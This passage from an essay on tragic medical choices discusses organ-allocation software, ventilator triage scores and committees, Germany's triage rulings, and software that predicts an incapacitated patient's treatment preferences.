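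Those systems also need monitoring. In September 2019, when staff updated the kidney and pancreas schemes, an untested change also got into the liver software. For eight days, this unintended change altered how many patients appeared as candidates for each liver, and some may have missed an offer as a result.

Public pressure can change the rules for allocating donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in the UK had been waiting five times longer than adults, partly because adults had priority for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. After protests from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced in December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. Some adults will now wait longer, and some who would have lived under the old rule may die. Software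 can apply either rule equally well, but the families had to persuade the people who set the rule.

Narayanan and colleagues worry more generally that automation favours utilitarian thinking because years of life are easy to add up. Many people feel that a patient born with liver disease deserves a liver more than one who drank heavily, but no committee would want to fix the size of a penalty for drinking. The worry is reasonable, though the liver scheme is less utilitarian than this suggests. It reserves a share of livers for people whose suffering the survival estimates miss, and ranks them by waiting time, which has nothing to do with maximising life. People can write non-utilitarian concerns into a formula if they are willing to defend them in public.

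### Ventilator scores and triage committees

When American hospitals planned for ventilator shortages in 2020, many intended to rank patients using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. This score rates the condition of six systems from 0 to 4 points each: the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A total near 24 means the patient is very likely to die, and most plans gave such patients low priority. A physician can add up the points by hand and show a family the calculation.

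The score was easy to read, but it was unfair to Black patients. Ashana and colleagues (2021) compared its predictions with patient outcomes in American hospitals and found that it overstated Black patients' risk of death. A hospital that relied on the score could have refused a ventilator to a Black patient and given it to a white patient who was less likely to survive. One plausible reason is the score's kidney component. Long-standing kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and it can add several points without making a patient much more likely to die that week.

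Unlike in the imagined hospital with two groups of patients, the same score here meant different things for different patients. That is an error of fact, and a better prediction would remove it without sacrificing one group to another. The error also weakens the case for preferring a simple score to a more accurate one that is harder to read, because a family can follow the addition and still have no way of knowing that the total is misleading.

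Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley proposed in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020 that a committee of respected clinicians who had volunteered, rather than bedside physicians, should decide who got a ventilator and when to take one away. The physicians and nurses caring for each patient could then keep acting as that patient's advocates and could appeal the committee's decisions. The proposal was meant partly to protect them from the distress of choosing, which is also Danaher's reason for delegating tragic choices to machines.

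Anyone who accepts this proposal gives up part of the case for strict reservation. The committee's members may never meet patient B and may know her only from a score and a few lines of notes. If a dying patient is owed a decision by somebody who has looked at her, the committee doesn't provide it. It also takes the burden of choosing away from the physician who knows her best.

The committee does provide people who can listen. If B's physician says the notes record an old kidney problem as new, the members can understand the point, correct the score and consider whether the same mistake has affected other patients. They can also meet B's daughter. Software alone would do none of this. But a hospital could let software rank the patients and keep the committee for appeals, as the review of the liver scheme has in effect recommended.

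That arrangement would spare the committee most of its choices, which matters if its members suffer as bedside physicians do. But the committee would see only the cases that somebody appealed, and might never see patients without a persistent family or a determined physician. Its members would need to review some cases that nobody had appealed, and to have enough time for each case that they do not become symbolic deciders.

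### The German triage ruling

Germany tried to settle some of these questions by statute. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature had to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short during the pandemic. Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that let doctors choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. Two experienced specialists had to agree on each decision. Doctors could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another with better prospects.

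Doctors challenged the law, and the Court declared the triage rules void in a decision announced in November 2025. It held that they interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, which includes freedom from outside instructions in medical matters. Such interference can be lawful, but it needs a proper legal basis, and the federal parliament lacked the power to pass these rules. Its power to act against infectious diseases covers measures to contain them, but not rules on how hospitals share out treatment when an epidemic has filled their beds.

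The Court ruled for the doctors mainly on the question of which legislature may set the rule, and Germany's states could pass rules of their own. It did not hold that only a doctor may choose between two patients, or that survival is the wrong standard. The case was not about software, but a state that required hospitals to follow a survival score would be telling doctors what to do in much the same way, and would have to justify it.

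The case also shows that doctors and patients may have different reasons for wanting a doctor to make the choice. Freedom to practise a profession is the doctor's right, but a disabled patient may be safer under a strict rule than under the judgement of a doctor who underestimates the patient's quality of life. Disabled people had asked the Court for protection in 2021.

### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

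Suppose that A, who received the ventilator, is still unconscious six weeks later. He may recover with severe disabilities, or treatment may only delay his death. His doctors ask his wife what he would have wanted. In much of the United States she would have the authority to decide, while in England his doctors would normally decide what was in his best interests after consulting her. In both places the law determines who decides, and A can't take part, though he is the one who bears the outcome.

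The choice is tragic because A has serious claims both to be kept alive and to be spared more suffering. His own wishes are a matter of fact and would help greatly to settle it, but his wife may not know them. The review of surrogates' accuracy mentioned earlier, by Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), pooled 16 studies that asked patients what they would want in imaginary medical situations and asked their relatives to guess. The relatives were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the subject.

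Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey large numbers of people about the treatment they would want, and software would use the answers to estimate what someone of the patient's age, sex, religion and so on would choose. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a more personal version, a language model trained, with the patient's consent, on his own writing and earlier medical decisions, which could suggest what he would have said.

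Whether a prediction draws on knowledge of the individual matters more than average accuracy suggests. Suppose that 75 per cent of people like A would want to stop treatment. Software that always predicted "stop" would be right 75 per cent of the time, more often than relatives are, but wrong about everyone who wanted to continue. A's wife is more likely to make mistakes overall, but she may know that he is one of the exceptions. A model trained on his own words might identify him as one too, if he had ever written about anything relevant.

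Inconsistency in people's own answers also limits how accurate a predictor can be. People in the kidney experiments did not always answer a contested question the same way twice. If A's views on life support wavered as much, even software that correctly predicted his usual answer would sometimes differ from what he would have said on the day. Researchers who test such a predictor should therefore ask patients the same questions twice and compare its errors with the patients' own changes of mind. They should also report how accurate it is for people with unusual preferences.

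Some people object that the decision belongs to the family. One version of this objection is based on A's own wishes. Many people would rather have a husband or wife decide for them, even with some mistakes, than a more accurate stranger. If A was one of them, following the software over his wife's objections would fail to respect his wishes even if it correctly predicted which treatment he would have picked.

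Another version is about his wife, who sits with him and may feel she owes it to him to make the decision herself, as with the mother who could give a kidney to only one of her children. This is a better reason to have a human decide than any that applies to a physician choosing between strangers. But it does not entitle her to ignore what he wanted, and not every relative wants the role.

The software could give her a prediction and leave the decision to her. A prediction she trusted might ease her burden as well as help him. But she might simply follow it, as many people followed the robot in the drone experiments. A doctor could reduce that risk by first asking her what she thinks A would want and why, then going through the prediction with her, including how often it is wrong about people like him.

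Medical bodies generally favour arrangements of this kind. The American Medical Association and the World Medical Association have both used the phrase "augmented intelligence" to stress that software should assist doctors rather than replace them. This principle is of limited help with tragic choices. It does not fit the liver scheme well, because the formula ranks patients before any surgeon receives an offer, yet few people want to return to the old system. It also gives no guidance on how doctors and families should divide a decision made with advice from software.

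A could have settled some of this himself. Doctors who ask people which treatments they would refuse could also ask who should decide if the answer is unclear, and whether that person should see a prediction or be bound by it. Someone could choose to rely on the software to spare his wife the decision, or he could ask her to decide whatever it predicted, and she would then know that he had accepted the risk of her being wrong.
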